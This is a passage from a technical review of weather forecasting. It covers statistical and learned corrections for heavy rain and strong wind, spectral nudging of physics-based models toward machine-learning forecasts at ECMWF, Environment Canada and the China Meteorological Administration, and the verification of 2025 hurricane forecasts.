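Quantile mapping is the general form of the quantile matching in the example. The forecaster pairs past forecasts and observations of the same rank, then replaces each new forecast with its observed partner. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a rain rate of about 4 mm an hour that occurs in 0.1% of forecasts. If observed rain reaches 6 mm an hour equally often, every forecast of 4 becomes 6. The mapping makes each amount occur about as often in the forecasts as in the observations, and applying it to each member of an ensemble keeps the members separate. But it raises a forecast of 4 to 6 even on days when no rain falls, because it can't distinguish those days from the ones when 6 mm an hour falls.

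In the East African test, quantile mapping brought the distribution of IFS-ENS rain close to the satellite record, even for the heaviest amounts. It also improved the average CRPS, though by less than IDR or the neural network did.

The probability-matched mean applies the same idea to a single map. It takes the location of the rain from the ensemble mean and the amounts from the members. With three members and four grid cells, it works like this:

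| | Cell 1 (mm) | Cell 2 (mm) | Cell 3 (mm) | Cell 4 (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Ensemble mean | 50 | 30 | 13 | 0 |
| Probability-matched mean | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

1. Sort all 12 values from the members: 90, 80, 50, 40, 10, 10 and six zeros.
2. Split them into four groups of three, one group per cell, and keep the middle value of each: 80, 10, 0 and 0.
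3. Give the largest to the cell with the highest ensemble mean, the next largest to the second highest, and so on.

The result has a realistic peak and fewer cells with light rain. But the map shows 80 mm in cell 1 and doesn't show that one member put the storm in cell 2. If all the members are too dry, the map is also too dry.

### Training for the heavy amounts

Another approach is to change the loss so that errors in heavy rain count for more. The threshold-weighted CRPS can be used for training as well as evaluation, but *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024), a study of EMOS wind forecasts, found that training with it improved the upper tail and worsened the overall CRPS. Raising the training threshold from the 80th to the 90th percentile made both effects larger.

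Hakvoort and colleagues found the same trade-off in forecasts two days ahead at the Dutch stations. They trained a linear EMOS model to count only errors at wind speeds above 12 m/s, roughly the 95th percentile. Compared with ordinary training, its Brier score improved by up to about 20% for winds above 15 m/s but became about 50% worse at some lower speeds. Because the model is linear, fitting it to the strongest winds makes it fit ordinary winds less well.

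A neural network is more flexible, and a gentler weighting suited it better. Hakvoort and colleagues used weights of the form

w(z) = c + Φ((z − μ)/σ)

where z is the wind speed and Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the speed μ. The constant c ensures that light winds still count. In the best version for the network, the weight rises only from about 1.2 in calm air to 1.9 at 20 m/s. With it, the network improved on ordinary training above 12 m/s and was no worse below. Above 17 m/s, however, the linear model that ignored light winds was still the best. The weighting also had to suit the model, because the network's weights gave the linear model almost no benefit.

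Wang and colleagues retrained TaiJi, their learned combination of physics-based and learned forecasts, to better predict rainfall of 30 mm or more in six hours. Only 0.06% of values on their 1.5° grid are that high, but they account for 3.1% of total rainfall. The first version of TaiJi, trained on absolute error, already had a higher critical success index (CSI) than each of its members at lead times of 24 to 48 hours. But it forecast too few of these heavy-rain events, and the shortfall grew with lead time. This is expected because minimizing absolute error steers forecasts toward the median.

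The second stage of training minimises a loss built from the CSI itself. The obstacle is that event counts change in jumps. Raising a forecast from 27 to 28 mm leaves the count of events above 30 mm unchanged, so training gets no signal that this was a step in the right direction. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each yes or no with a smooth value between 0 and 1. A forecast of 28 mm counts as 0.12 of an event, 30 mm as 0.5 and 33 mm as 0.95. If F is the total for the forecasts, O the total for the observations and H the sum of their products (the soft version of the hits), the loss is

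1 − H/(F + O − H) + λ(F/O − 1)²

The fraction H/(F + O − H) is the CSI. The last term is zero when the forecast has as many events as the observations, so the network can't raise its CSI just by forecasting heavy rain everywhere. λ sets the weight of this term.

After this training, TaiJi's frequency bias stayed near 1 at every range up to 84 hours. Its CSI was about the same as before at 12 hours but markedly higher from 24 hours onward. The retrained version also had the highest CSI from 48 hours onward over the densely populated areas that hold half the world's people. Wang and colleagues compared it with a benchmark that picks, in hindsight, the member that warned earliest of each event. TaiJi did not detect events significantly earlier than this benchmark, but it forecast them more consistently from one run to the next.

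This is the clearest evidence that a hybrid combination can recover heavy rain that its members lack, since all of them forecast such events too rarely. But the test's reference is ERA5, which itself contains too little heavy rain, so a frequency bias of 1 against ERA5 is probably below 1 against rain gauges. The loss also barely distinguishes between amounts above the threshold, since 40 mm and 90 mm both count as one event. A model trained this way could forecast 30 mm at the right frequency and still forecast amounts above 80 mm far too rarely.

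### Adversarial and generative corrections

Adversarial training does not require choosing a threshold. It trains two networks against each other, one to generate rain maps and the other to distinguish them from real ones. *Improving Post-Processing for Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Deep Learning* (Lee, Yang and Kim, 2025) used it to correct rain forecasts over the Korean Peninsula.

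1. The first network, the generator, takes 80 weather variables from ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, HRES, and draws a map of three-hour rain on a 2 km grid.
2. The second, the discriminator, looks at patches of about 270 km across from either a generated map or a radar map, and estimates the probability D that the patch is real.
3. The generator trains to minimise log(1 − D) + 100 × (0.8 × absolute error + 0.2 × squared error), averaged over the training maps.

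The error terms alone would favor a blurred map. But a blurred map is easy to tell from radar, so D is close to zero and the first term is high. To lower that term, the generator has to produce sharp cores of heavy rain.

Lee and colleagues trained the system on three warm seasons and tested it on forecasts up to three days ahead in the summer of 2024. The global models, including GraphCast, forecast 25 mm in six hours too rarely, while the corrected forecast had a frequency bias close to 1 and the best CSI. The corrected forecast also did best at 50 mm in six hours, though it predicted that amount slightly too rarely on the first day. GraphCast did worst at 50 mm, but it was at a disadvantage because the test compared all forecasts with radar on a 2 km grid, far finer than its own. Lee and colleagues did not test a corrected version of GraphCast, so the result is better evidence about correction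 than about which model to correct.

The correction can't move a storm that HRES puts in the wrong place. On 9 July 2024, HRES placed a low-pressure system slightly too far north, and the corrected rain was also too far north, though its pattern was closer to the radar's. The correction also did poorly on scattered summer showers. On 5 August it underestimated both their extent and their intensity, while HRES gave a better idea of where they might form. Lee and colleagues had deliberately left HRES's rain forecast out of the input so that the network would not copy its bias, but this also means the network has to learn more than the remaining error. They now suggest that including the forecast could help with showers.

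Adversarial training doesn't guarantee realistic extremes. Cooper and colleagues also used an adversarial network, which corrected the excess of light rain well but forecast more than about 80 mm a day even less often than the raw IFS-ENS did. They attribute the shortage of heavy rain to the training loss, which puts little emphasis on rare amounts because they make up little of the total probability. Applying quantile mapping to the network's output restored the heavy amounts but made the CRPS worse, the same conflict as in the example of 46 and 70 mm.

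Diffusion models show a similar pattern for other variables. In *Development and Evaluation of a 1.5 km CorrDiff Downscaling System*, Lee (2026) trained a regression network to add local detail to temperature and wind over Korea, then a diffusion model to generate the fine detail that the regression smooths out. Adding the diffusion model caught more of the hottest 1% of temperatures but raised the RMSE.

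### Corrections weeks ahead

Correction matters even more three to four weeks ahead, because forecasts at that range contain so little information. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, correct the probabilities directly with a method they call probabilistic bias correction, which works on weekly averages in grid boxes 1.5° wide.

1. Convert the ensemble into probabilities for five categories, from the driest fifth of past weeks to the wettest.
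2. Adjust these with corrections for each place, date and category, learned from the periods of past forecasts that predict the error best.
3. Separately, blend the original probabilities with recent observations and the normal values for the time of year.
4. Average the two results.

The skill score is the fraction by which a forecast reduces the error of always giving each category 20%. Between 2016 and 2024, the raw ECMWF ensemble scored only about 0.02 for rain, and the correction roughly tripled that. For AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's learned model for these ranges, the correction doubled the average score over rain, temperature and pressure in 2025 from 0.03. In autumn 2025, a Microsoft-led team entered a combination of two corrected forecasts in ECMWF's real-time forecasting competition and came first for every variable and range, against 34 other teams and six weather centres. Its score for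 rain was 0.06 to 0.07, while the corrected forecasts of all six centres did worse than the normal values. ECMWF announced that the team also won the winter round.

To test extremes, Guan and colleagues retrained the method on 20 categories and scored its forecasts of the chance of a week in the wettest 5%. It improved on ECMWF's standard correction at 96% of grid points. Around floods recorded between 2016 and 2026, raw ECMWF forecasts had a skill of 0.04 to 0.06. The new method raised that skill by 76–92%, while the standard correction reduced it to almost zero.

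The standard correction compares each member with the model's own past forecasts instead of with observations. A member counts as extremely wet if it exceeds the model's own 95th percentile, which amounts to quantile mapping. This corrects how often the model forecasts extremes, but it doesn't shrink forecasts toward the mean when the signal is weak. In the example of 46 and 70 mm, if the correlation fell to 0.3, quantile matching would have a squared error of 202, compared with 144 for always forecasting the mean and 131 for least squares. This probably explains much of why the standard correction does so badly three weeks ahead.

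The flood result calls for some caution because Guan and colleagues selected those cases by their outcome, which favours a raw ensemble that is too wet. The result over all weeks and grid points doesn't have this problem, but the improved skill is small, and a wet week over a box about 165 km wide is very different from a cloudburst.

### Too few extremes to learn from

Corrections for heavy rain are fitted to very few cases. Cooper and colleagues fitted each of their quantile mappings to 10,000 points, so only about ten points determine the amount exceeded by one value in 1,000, and several of those may come from the same storm. The Dutch wind scores were very uncertain above 15 m/s. A single extreme can also spoil a fit. Kocsis and Baran found that EMOS sometimes produced absurd coefficients after a very strong wind in the 60-day window, and they had to add a penalty on large values.

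A longer training record contains more extremes, but it includes forecasts from older versions of the model. A 60-day window adapts quickly to an upgrade but will usually miss a 1-in-100-day rainfall. The IFS-ENS grid changed from about 18 km to 9 km less than a month into the first East African test year, and a later upgrade changed the ensemble spread. Cooper and colleagues think that retraining on the current version would improve their results. Wang and colleagues train TaiJi on a single year and see this as an advantage because they can refit it with little computation after each upgrade, but one year contains few heavy-rain events.

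Centres can avoid much of this conflict with hindcasts, which are forecasts of past years made with the current model. ECMWF runs hindcasts for the previous 20 years with its extended-range ensemble, and Cooper and colleagues plan to use 20 years of hindcasts for East Africa. Hindcasts take much more computing with a physics-based model than with a learned one. But a learned model's forecasts for years in its own training data will look better than its real forecasts, so a correction fitted to them would be too weak.

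Record rainfall is the hardest case. IDR gives no probability to amounts above the highest observation in its training data, so it can't forecast a record. Quantile mapping has no pair for a forecast larger than any in the past, so the forecaster has to choose a rule for correcting it. If the largest past forecast, 60 mm, is paired with an observed 70 mm, then for a new forecast of 90 mm, adding the same 10 mm gives 100 mm, keeping the same ratio gives 105 mm, and capping at the largest observation gives 70 mm.

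Starting from a physics-based forecast helps with heavy rain because the model can produce amounts that have never occurred, and a correction that adjusts its rain keeps some of the excess. The least-squares line in the example would turn a forecast of 150 mm into 111 mm, which may still be a record. EMOS improved IFS-ENS forecasts of record heat, but the studies of records did not cover rain. Messori and colleagues warn that hybrid forecasts can still lose skill in extreme or unusual weather.

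## Can a learned model steer a physics-based one?

A learned correction starts from a finished forecast, so it can make rain heavier but cannot move a misplaced storm. Spectral nudging can move storms and their rain because it steers the broad flow while the physics-based model runs. In tests in Canada, at ECMWF and in China, nudged models forecast the broad pattern much better than the same models did alone. Rain forecasts improved much less, and at ECMWF heavy rain stayed about as rare as in the physics-based model alone.

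### Choosing the waves

A computer can describe a weather map as a sum of waves of different lengths. The longest waves describe the contrast between the tropics and the poles and the large troughs and ridges that steer the weather, while the shortest describe fronts and squalls. Each wave has a number, which is roughly how many times it fits around the globe. The IFS already does part of its calculation in this form.

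Polichtchouk and colleagues nudged only waves 0 to 20 of each IFS-ENS member. Wave 20 is about 2,000 km long at the equator. The IFS goes up to wave 1,279, and waves 21 and up follow the model's own equations.

In these long waves, they nudged virtual temperature, which is temperature adjusted to account for moist air being lighter than dry air, and vorticity, the local spin of the wind. They left out divergence, the rate at which air spreads apart or flows together, because nudging it distorted a twice-daily tide in the atmosphere and made pressure forecasts in the tropics worse. The learned forecast has values only every six hours, so it samples this tide just twice per cycle.

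The 2,000 km limit keeps the physics-based model from taking on the blur in GraphCast's shorter waves. Husain, Separovic and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill*, measured the shortest waves that still had at least 90% of their proper strength in GraphCast's forecasts. These were about 1,000 km long one day ahead and 2,500 to 2,700 km by days three to five.

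AIFS-ENS does not blur in this way, so Polichtchouk and colleagues also tried nudging shorter waves in a coarser version of the IFS. Nudging waves down to about 1,000 km improved upper-air scores by only another 1–2%, and going down to about 500 km brought no further improvement. They kept the 2,000 km limit to be cautious.

### How strong the pull is

Nudging adds one term to the model's equations:

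rate of change of X = P − f × g × (X − L)/τ

X is the long-wave part of virtual temperature or vorticity in the physics-based model, and L is the same quantity in the learned forecast. P is the change that the physics-based model's equations produce. The relaxation time τ sets how strongly X is pulled toward L, and f and g are factors between 0 and 1 that weaken the pull early in the forecast and high in the atmosphere.

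Suppose the long-wave temperature somewhere is 10 °C in the IFS and 13 °C in the learned forecast. With τ at 12 hours and both factors at 1, the first 450-second step moves the IFS about 0.03 °C toward the learned value. If nothing else changed, the gap would shrink from 3 °C to 1.1 °C after 12 hours and 0.4 °C after a day.

But the physics-based model's own equations still change the forecast. If they push the temperature away from the learned value by 0.1 °C an hour and the relaxation time is 12 hours, the gap settles at 1.2 °C, where the push and the pull balance. A shorter relaxation time keeps the result closer to the learned forecast. Husain and colleagues used 12 hours, and ECMWF's tests confirmed that this was the best value for the IFS. In *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting* (2025), the Shanghai Typhoon Model uses six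 hours to match the interval between forecasts from FuXi, the learned model that guides it.

The factor f phases in the nudging gradually, because the IFS is more accurate without it in the first hours. It rises from 0.12 at the start to 0.5 after 2.4 hours and 0.98 after about seven hours.

The factor g switches nudging off above the tropopause, where learned models are no better than the IFS. It is close to zero at the tropopause, 0.5 five model levels below it and 0.99 ten levels below it. The tropopause is near 16 km in the tropics and 9 km at the poles, so the model has to find its height everywhere at every step, which accounts for most of the extra computing. A fixed upper limit would need much less computing, but it would have to be low enough for the poles, and the tropics would then lose nudging in the layers where it helps most.

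### Why the peaks survive

An average of two maps flattens peaks because it mixes the small-scale detail along with the broad pattern. Nudging mixes only the broad pattern. *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting* gives a simple formula for the result:

nudged = physics + ω × (long waves of learned − long waves of physics)

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. At some point in a storm, suppose that the long waves contribute 20 m/s to the physics-based wind and the finer detail adds 12 m/s. In a blurred learned forecast, the long waves contribute 26 m/s and the detail adds 2 m/s. The plain average of the two forecasts is 30 m/s. With ω at 0.5, the nudged wind is 35 m/s, because the long-wave part rises to 23 m/s and the physics-based model keeps all of its 12 m/s of detail.

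The physics-based model calculates rain from the steered winds and temperatures, and the rain itself is not nudged. If the steering moves a low-pressure system 200 km east, the model therefore produces new rain there at full strength. The resulting map shows one storm, whereas an average of the two models' maps would show two weaker ones.

The long waves are still a compromise between two forecasts, so they may be somewhat flattened. ECMWF's measurements suggest the flattening is small. Ten days ahead, waves in the nudged ensemble were only about 1–2% weaker than those in IFS-ENS over most wavelengths, including some that are not nudged.

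### A learned partner for each member

Nudging all 50 members of an ensemble toward the same learned forecast risks making them too alike. Two members whose long-wave temperatures differed by 4 °C would be only 1.5 °C apart after 12 hours, unless the weather drove them apart again. In ECMWF's tests, careless nudging produced an ensemble with too little spread.

Polichtchouk and colleagues therefore gave each IFS member its own AIFS-ENS member to follow. Each pair starts from the same altered analysis, so the pull preserves the differences between the pairs' starting states. As uncertainty grows, the 50 learned forecasts drift apart and pull the 50 physics-based forecasts apart too. Random variations in the approximated physics add differences at smaller scales.

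To steer an ensemble, the guide has to be a model trained to produce a distribution of forecasts, such as AIFS-ENS. Running AIFS Single from 50 altered starting states would give too little spread. ECMWF steers its single nudged forecast with a version of AIFS Single, because AIFS Single is usually more accurate than one AIFS-ENS member.

### Canada's hybrid

Husain and colleagues were the first to steer a global weather forecast this way. They nudged GEM, Canada's global physics-based model, toward GraphCast's forecasts at heights between about 1.5 and 10 km. They used 60 ten-day forecasts from the winter of 2022 and 62 from the summer. GEM ran on a 15 km grid, and GraphCast started from Canada's analyses without retraining.

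The nudged model's forecasts were as accurate as unnudged forecasts with lead times up to 34 hours shorter. Husain and colleagues checked the models mainly against weather balloon observations, which are less biased towards either model than an analysis would be. Precipitation forecasts also improved.

Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) announced on 27 May 2026 that a hybrid of this kind was in daily operation after more than a year of testing, and called it the first in the world. The learned model that steers it is GEML, which Canadian researchers trained with GraphCast's published code, first on ERA5 and then on recent analyses from ECMWF and Canada. CHAT News Today's *Environment Canada to use AI in new weather forecasting model* (2026) reports the agency's claim that the six-day forecast will be as accurate as the five-day forecast used to be.

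The gain comes late in the forecast. In *Advancing global weather prediction at ECCC using spectral-nudging-based hybrid NWP-MLWP modelling*, the system's developers, Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2026), report negligible improvement in the first 72 hours and fairly small improvements near the ground at every range. Most heavy-rain warnings go out within those 72 hours. The developers attribute the short-range weakness mainly to the wavelength limit, since much of the error in the first days is in waves shorter than 2,000 km. They attribute the weak gains near the ground to the small number of levels GEML has in the lowest part of the atmosphere.

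To nudge shorter waves, they first had to stop GEML from blurring those waves. Their adjusted loss penalises errors in strength and position separately. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, halving a forecast's variability lowered its squared error from 1 to 0.75. The same change raises the adjusted loss from 1 to 1.25, so training no longer favours weakening the forecast.

Separovic and colleagues nudged GEM toward the retrained GEML with a limit between 1,000 and 1,500 km, and also nudged humidity and lower levels. In the northern middle and high latitudes, the RMSE was 5–15% lower than in the unnudged model on days two to five. This version beat the standard hybrid at short range, but its errors were up to 10% larger beyond day three in winter and day six in summer. A centre may therefore need one kind of nudging for the first few days and another for the following week. Canada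 plans to add nudging to its kilometre-scale models in 2027 and to its global ensemble in 2028.

### ECMWF's single forecast

Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, ran the same kind of test with ECMWF's single 9 km IFS forecast. They used 644 ten-day forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026, a much longer record than the Canadian one. The nudged IFS gained up to 1.5 days of skill in the tropics and 12 to 18 hours elsewhere.

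They also avoided one of the Canadian problems by training a special version of AIFS Single on all 137 levels of the IFS. The usual version has only 13 levels, and filling in the rest at each step increased the computation for the IFS run by 25–30%, compared with 13% for the special version. Using the usual version also ruled out nudging near the ground and made the first three days of the forecast less accurate. The special version has a coarse grid of about 120 km, which is enough because the IFS follows it only at wavelengths longer than 2,000 km.

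Training the guide on more recent data also improved scores, by up to 10% when its last stage of training used analyses up to 2023 rather than 2020. A centre would therefore have to keep retraining its guide.

Nudging also reduced the number of very bad forecasts, called busts. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues counted a six-day forecast of 500 hPa geopotential as a bust when its correlation with the observed departures from normal was below 40%.

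| Region | Busts in the IFS | Busts in the nudged IFS |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6 | 3 |
| North America | 14 | 9 |
| East Asia | 12 | 5 |

These counts are small, but they fell in all three regions. AIFS Single had slightly fewer busts than the nudged IFS, often on different dates.

The evidence is weaker for heavy rain. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues scored the part of each error that lay above 30 mm a day at weather stations in the Northern Hemisphere. Nudging reduced this error by up to 5% in hilly and mountainous areas in summer, but increased it slightly, though not significantly, in winter. Blurring can improve this kind of score for single forecasts, but it is unlikely to explain the summer gain because the nudged IFS had nearly the same small-scale variability as the ordinary one. Errors for extreme heat and cold fell more consistently, by up to 9% over flat land.

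### The nudged ensemble

Polichtchouk and colleagues then ran the full 50-member IFS-ENS at 9 km with and without nudging, making 15-day forecasts 207 times between 20 October 2025 and 12 May 2026. They scored both 50-member versions with the fair CRPS, so none of the gain comes from extra members, whereas some of the gain from pooling does.

In the tropics, the nudged ensemble gained up to two days of skill, and scores for upper-air wind and temperature improved by up to 25%. Elsewhere the gain was about half a day. The error of the ensemble mean and the spread both fell, but the error fell somewhat more, so the two matched slightly better from about day six.

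The size of the improvement near the ground depends heavily on what the forecasts are compared with. Scores for temperature near the ground and wind over the ocean improved by up to 15% against ECMWF's analysis, but near-surface scores improved by only 1–3% against weather stations. One likely reason is that the learned model was trained on ECMWF's analyses, so steering the IFS toward it also brings the IFS closer to them. Another is that station measurements depend on hills, valleys and soil, which nudging does not change. The station figure is more relevant to someone who wants tomorrow's temperature in a town.

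The CRPS for rain improved by up to 3% when measured against station observations. A few forecasts got worse. In the tropics, the error in near-surface dew point rose by about 2% for the first six days, and in winter some temperature forecasts for several kilometres up were worse after day 12.

The comparison with AIFS-ENS is less flattering to the hybrid than the comparison with IFS-ENS:

| Forecast | Nudged ensemble compared with IFS-ENS | AIFS-ENS compared with the nudged ensemble |
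|---|---|---|
| Upper-air wind and temperature | Much better | About equal, but better for tropical temperature |
| Wind at 10 m | Better | Much worse |
| Temperature at 2 m | Slightly better | Much better, especially in the first week |
| Rain (CRPS) | Up to 3% better | Better in the tropics and Southern Hemisphere, worse over Europe at longer ranges |

The AIFS-ENS in this test had a 28 km grid, which probably explains its poor wind scores. ECMWF replaced this version on 12 May 2026, the last day of the test.

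### Heavy rain and strong wind at weather stations

In the station comparison by Polichtchouk and colleagues, all three ensembles forecast heavy rain too rarely, though to different degrees. The pattern was similar five days ahead and at other lead times.

The nudged ensemble and IFS-ENS forecast heavy 24-hour rain almost equally often, and AIFS-ENS forecast it less often. AIFS-ENS also forecast the fewest strong winds, and above about 15 to 20 m/s their frequency dropped off much faster than in the other two. All three forecast extreme cold too rarely, but AIFS-ENS came closest to the frequency observed at stations, and nudging made little difference.

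Nudging therefore preserved the physics-based model's extremes, as its designers intended. Unlike averaging, it did not make heavy rain rarer. It did not make heavy rain more frequent either, so the 3% gain in CRPS probably comes from predicting the location and timing of rain more accurately.

Part of the shortage at stations comes from comparing point measurements with grid-box averages. This exaggerates the dry bias most for AIFS-ENS, which has the largest boxes, so grid size explains part of the gap between it and the others. The nudged ensemble and IFS-ENS use the same grid, so this problem does not affect the close match between them.

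### A Chinese hybrid

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Online Spectral Nudging-Based Correction System*, nudged CMA-GFS, the China Meteorological Administration's global physics-based model, toward FuXi. The nudged model forecast the large-scale flow about as well as FuXi. For heavy rain, it combined FuXi's better placement with CMA-GFS's more realistic amounts. Both results agree with ECMWF's, although the two centres used different models.

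FuXi had an advantage in the test that it would not have in daily forecasting, because it started from ERA5 instead of an operational analysis. When it started from China's own analysis, its forecasts stayed useful for one to two fewer days. The skill of the guiding model limits how much nudging can improve a forecast, so the centre would first have to retrain FuXi on its own analyses or adjust those analyses to resemble ERA5.

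### Learned forecasts at the edges of a regional model

A learned model can also steer a regional physics-based model, which calculates the weather on a fine grid inside a limited area and takes the weather at the edges from a global forecast. If the learned model makes that global forecast, it controls what enters the area, while the physics-based model produces the rain inside it. Weather moving at 10 m/s crosses an area 3,000 km wide in about three and a half days, so after a week the broad pattern inside depends mostly on the forecast at the edges.

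In late July 2023, extreme rain fell on North China for several days. Yin, Li and colleagues report that flooding affected 1.3 million people and that forecasters had greatly underestimated the rain. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Improvement of disastrous extreme precipitation forecasting in North China*, reran the event with WRF, a widely used regional model, taking the conditions at the edges of its domain from either the learned model Pangu-Weather or NOAA's GFS.

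WRF gave useful forecasts of more than 400 mm of rain up to three days ahead when GFS supplied its boundary conditions, and up to 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather did. "Useful" here means a CSI of about 0.1, or one hit for every nine misses and false alarms combined. For such an extreme amount more than a week ahead, even a forecast that weak could justify early preparations, but it isn't accurate enough for deciding which towns to evacuate.

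The gain of five and a half days was also measured against a weak competitor. A Chinese evaluation of eight forecasting systems for the same storm, *"23·7"华北特大暴雨数值预报检验评估*, found that ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast generally placed the rain correctly up to eight days ahead. ECMWF's ensemble indicated totals above 100 mm up to 14 days ahead, though it could not forecast amounts above 600 mm. Comparing Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's forecast as the input at WRF's edges would have been a harder test, and could have separated the benefit of the learned model from the benefit of avoiding GFS.

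Testing on a severe flood chosen after the event also favours any system that tends to forecast heavy rain. A fair test would run both versions of WRF through a whole rainy season and count the false alarms. Messori and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jin and others in which WRF, using boundary conditions from an extended version of Pangu-Weather, had lower temperature and wind errors than ECMWF's HRES, but the study did not systematically test extremes.

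### Why not use the learned ensemble alone?

AIFS-ENS is about as accurate as the nudged ensemble above the ground and much better for temperature near the ground. It also needs far less computing. The learned guide produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute per member on one GPU, while nudging adds about 9% to the computing needed to run the IFS ensemble. A centre that doesn't already run a global physics-based ensemble would have little reason to start one just to nudge it.

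A centre that runs a nudged ensemble gets most of the learned model's large-scale skill for that 9%. It keeps the physics-based model's better near-surface winds, its heavier rain and the full list of products that users expect, many of which learned models do not forecast. Nudging also improves tropical cyclone tracks without weakening the storms. If something goes wrong, forecasters can switch off the nudging and return to the ordinary ensemble.

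Nudging does not correct the physics-based model's rain bias. Schmitt and colleagues found that IFS-ENS has a frequency bias of about 0.3 above 50 mm, so its members can catch at most about 30 of every 100 such events, even if steering puts every forecast event in the right place. The nudged ensemble has almost the same tail as IFS-ENS, so it has almost the same limit.

Changing the physics is one of two remedies that could raise that ceiling. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues doubled the amount of surrounding air that mixes into the model's thunderstorms, which made clusters of tropical storms look more realistic but made the large-scale forecast worse. Nudging cut the damage to upper-level wind and temperature by about half and preserved the improvement in the storms. They ran this experiment to check that nudging does not hide the effects of changes to the physics. The result also suggests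 that nudging could make it easier to adopt rain schemes that ECMWF would otherwise reject, though they tested only one change and scored it over a single month.

The other remedy is to correct the nudged forecast afterwards. Nudging can improve where the rain falls, and a correction can then adjust how much falls. But nudged hindcasts would have the same flaw as purely learned ones, because the learned model guiding them trained on those years. Polichtchouk and colleagues avoided this problem for ECMWF's index of extreme weather by comparing nudged forecasts with past forecasts from the ordinary IFS, and the index still improved.

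Nudging can also pass on the learned model's errors. If AIFS-ENS wrongly forecasts a flow pattern that is rare in its training data, it pulls the IFS toward the same error. Neither ECMWF study scored record-breaking events separately, although some learned models did worst on them.

Pooling AIFS-ENS with the nudged ensemble helps less than pooling it with IFS-ENS, because nudging makes the ensemble's large-scale errors more like those of AIFS-ENS. Polichtchouk and colleagues compared the nudged ensemble with IFS-ENS and with AIFS-ENS, but not with a pool of those two, which ECMWF could make from forecasts it already runs. Such a pool would probably come close to the nudged ensemble on upper-air scores, but its heavy-rain tail would lie between those of IFS-ENS and AIFS-ENS and so be lighter than the nudged ensemble's.

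## What do tropical cyclone forecasts show?

Tropical cyclones are a clear operational test of combining models because a storm's track and intensity depend on very different scales of weather. The broad flow around a cyclone carries it along, so its track depends on large atmospheric waves, which learned models forecast well. Its intensity, the highest sustained wind near the surface, depends on thunderstorms in a core that may be only tens of kilometres across. According to Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa*, global models traditionally forecast the track well but were too coarse to capture the core, while fine regional models captured the core but lacked the global context needed to forecast the track.

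### Averaging storms instead of maps

A consensus forecast averages the latitudes and longitudes of the storm centre predicted by several models, and averages their predicted top winds for intensity. Averaging the weather maps instead would split the storm in two. For example, two models might both forecast a pressure of 950 hPa at the centre and 1,005 hPa at a distance of 300 km, but put the centre 300 km apart. The averaged map would have two lows of about 978 hPa, while the consensus would have one storm of 950 hPa halfway between the two predicted centres.

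An average of the models' tracks can also be wrong. If one model predicts landfall in Louisiana and another in Florida, the average track may reach the coast between them, where neither model predicted landfall. Forecasters therefore look at the separate tracks as well.

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) uses two kinds of consensus forecast. A simple consensus gives every model the same weight. A corrected consensus, such as HCCA, weights the models by past performance and is designed to remove their biases.

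The National Hurricane Center publishes each forecast three hours after its nominal start, before the large physics-based models have finished running. Its forecasters therefore shift the previous run to match the storm's current position and strength. The shift adds back some of the wind that a coarse model lacks at the start, so scores for the shifted forecasts partly hide the model's weak-wind bias.

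### The 2025 season

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, scored the 2025 forecasts against best-track data. The table gives average errors in the Atlantic, and every row covers the same cases (103 track forecasts at three days and 59 at five). A knot is about 0.5 m/s.

| Forecast | Track, 1 day (km) | Track, 3 days (km) | Track, 5 days (km) | Wind, 1 day (knots) | Wind, 3 days (knots) | Wind, 5 days (knots) |
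|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHC official | 58 | 151 | 312 | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Corrected consensus (HCCA) | 58 | 162 | 301 | 9.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| Simple consensus | 67 | 183 | 351 | 9.6 | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| DeepMind ensemble mean (learned) | 49 | 123 | 321 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
| ECMWF (physics-based, global) | 70 | 190 | 323 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| GFS (physics-based, global) | 85 | 238 | 671 | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
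| HAFS-A (physics-based, regional) | 84 | 198 | 334 | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
| Baseline from past storms | 164 | 544 | 794 | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |

The consensus rows almost certainly contain no learned weather model. CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), a notice from a research institute that works with NHC, described efforts in April 2026 to add DeepMind's model to both the simple consensus and HCCA. NHC's intensity aid NNIC is a neural network, but it combines older statistical and physics-based models rather than learned weather models.

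The simple consensus had smaller track errors than every physics-based model in the comparison from one to three days ahead. At four and five days, ECMWF's model alone did better, probably because the consensus gave equal weight to much less accurate models. HCCA's track errors were 12–14% smaller than those of the simple consensus at the three ranges in the table.

DeepMind's single system forecast storm tracks more accurately than both kinds of consensus up to three days ahead. Its three-day track error was 24% lower than HCCA's, but HCCA was slightly more accurate at five days.

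The formula for the error of an average, with average errors used in place of standard deviations, roughly shows when blending the two forecasts would help. At three days, an equal average would beat DeepMind's model alone only if the correlation between the two sets of errors were below about 0.48. At five days, when the two are almost equally accurate, the correlation would only need to be below about 0.87. Wallace Hogsett, then NHC's science officer, argued in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that physics-based and learned models make different types of errors and are therefore highly complementary. That would favour blending, but the verification report does not give the correlation.

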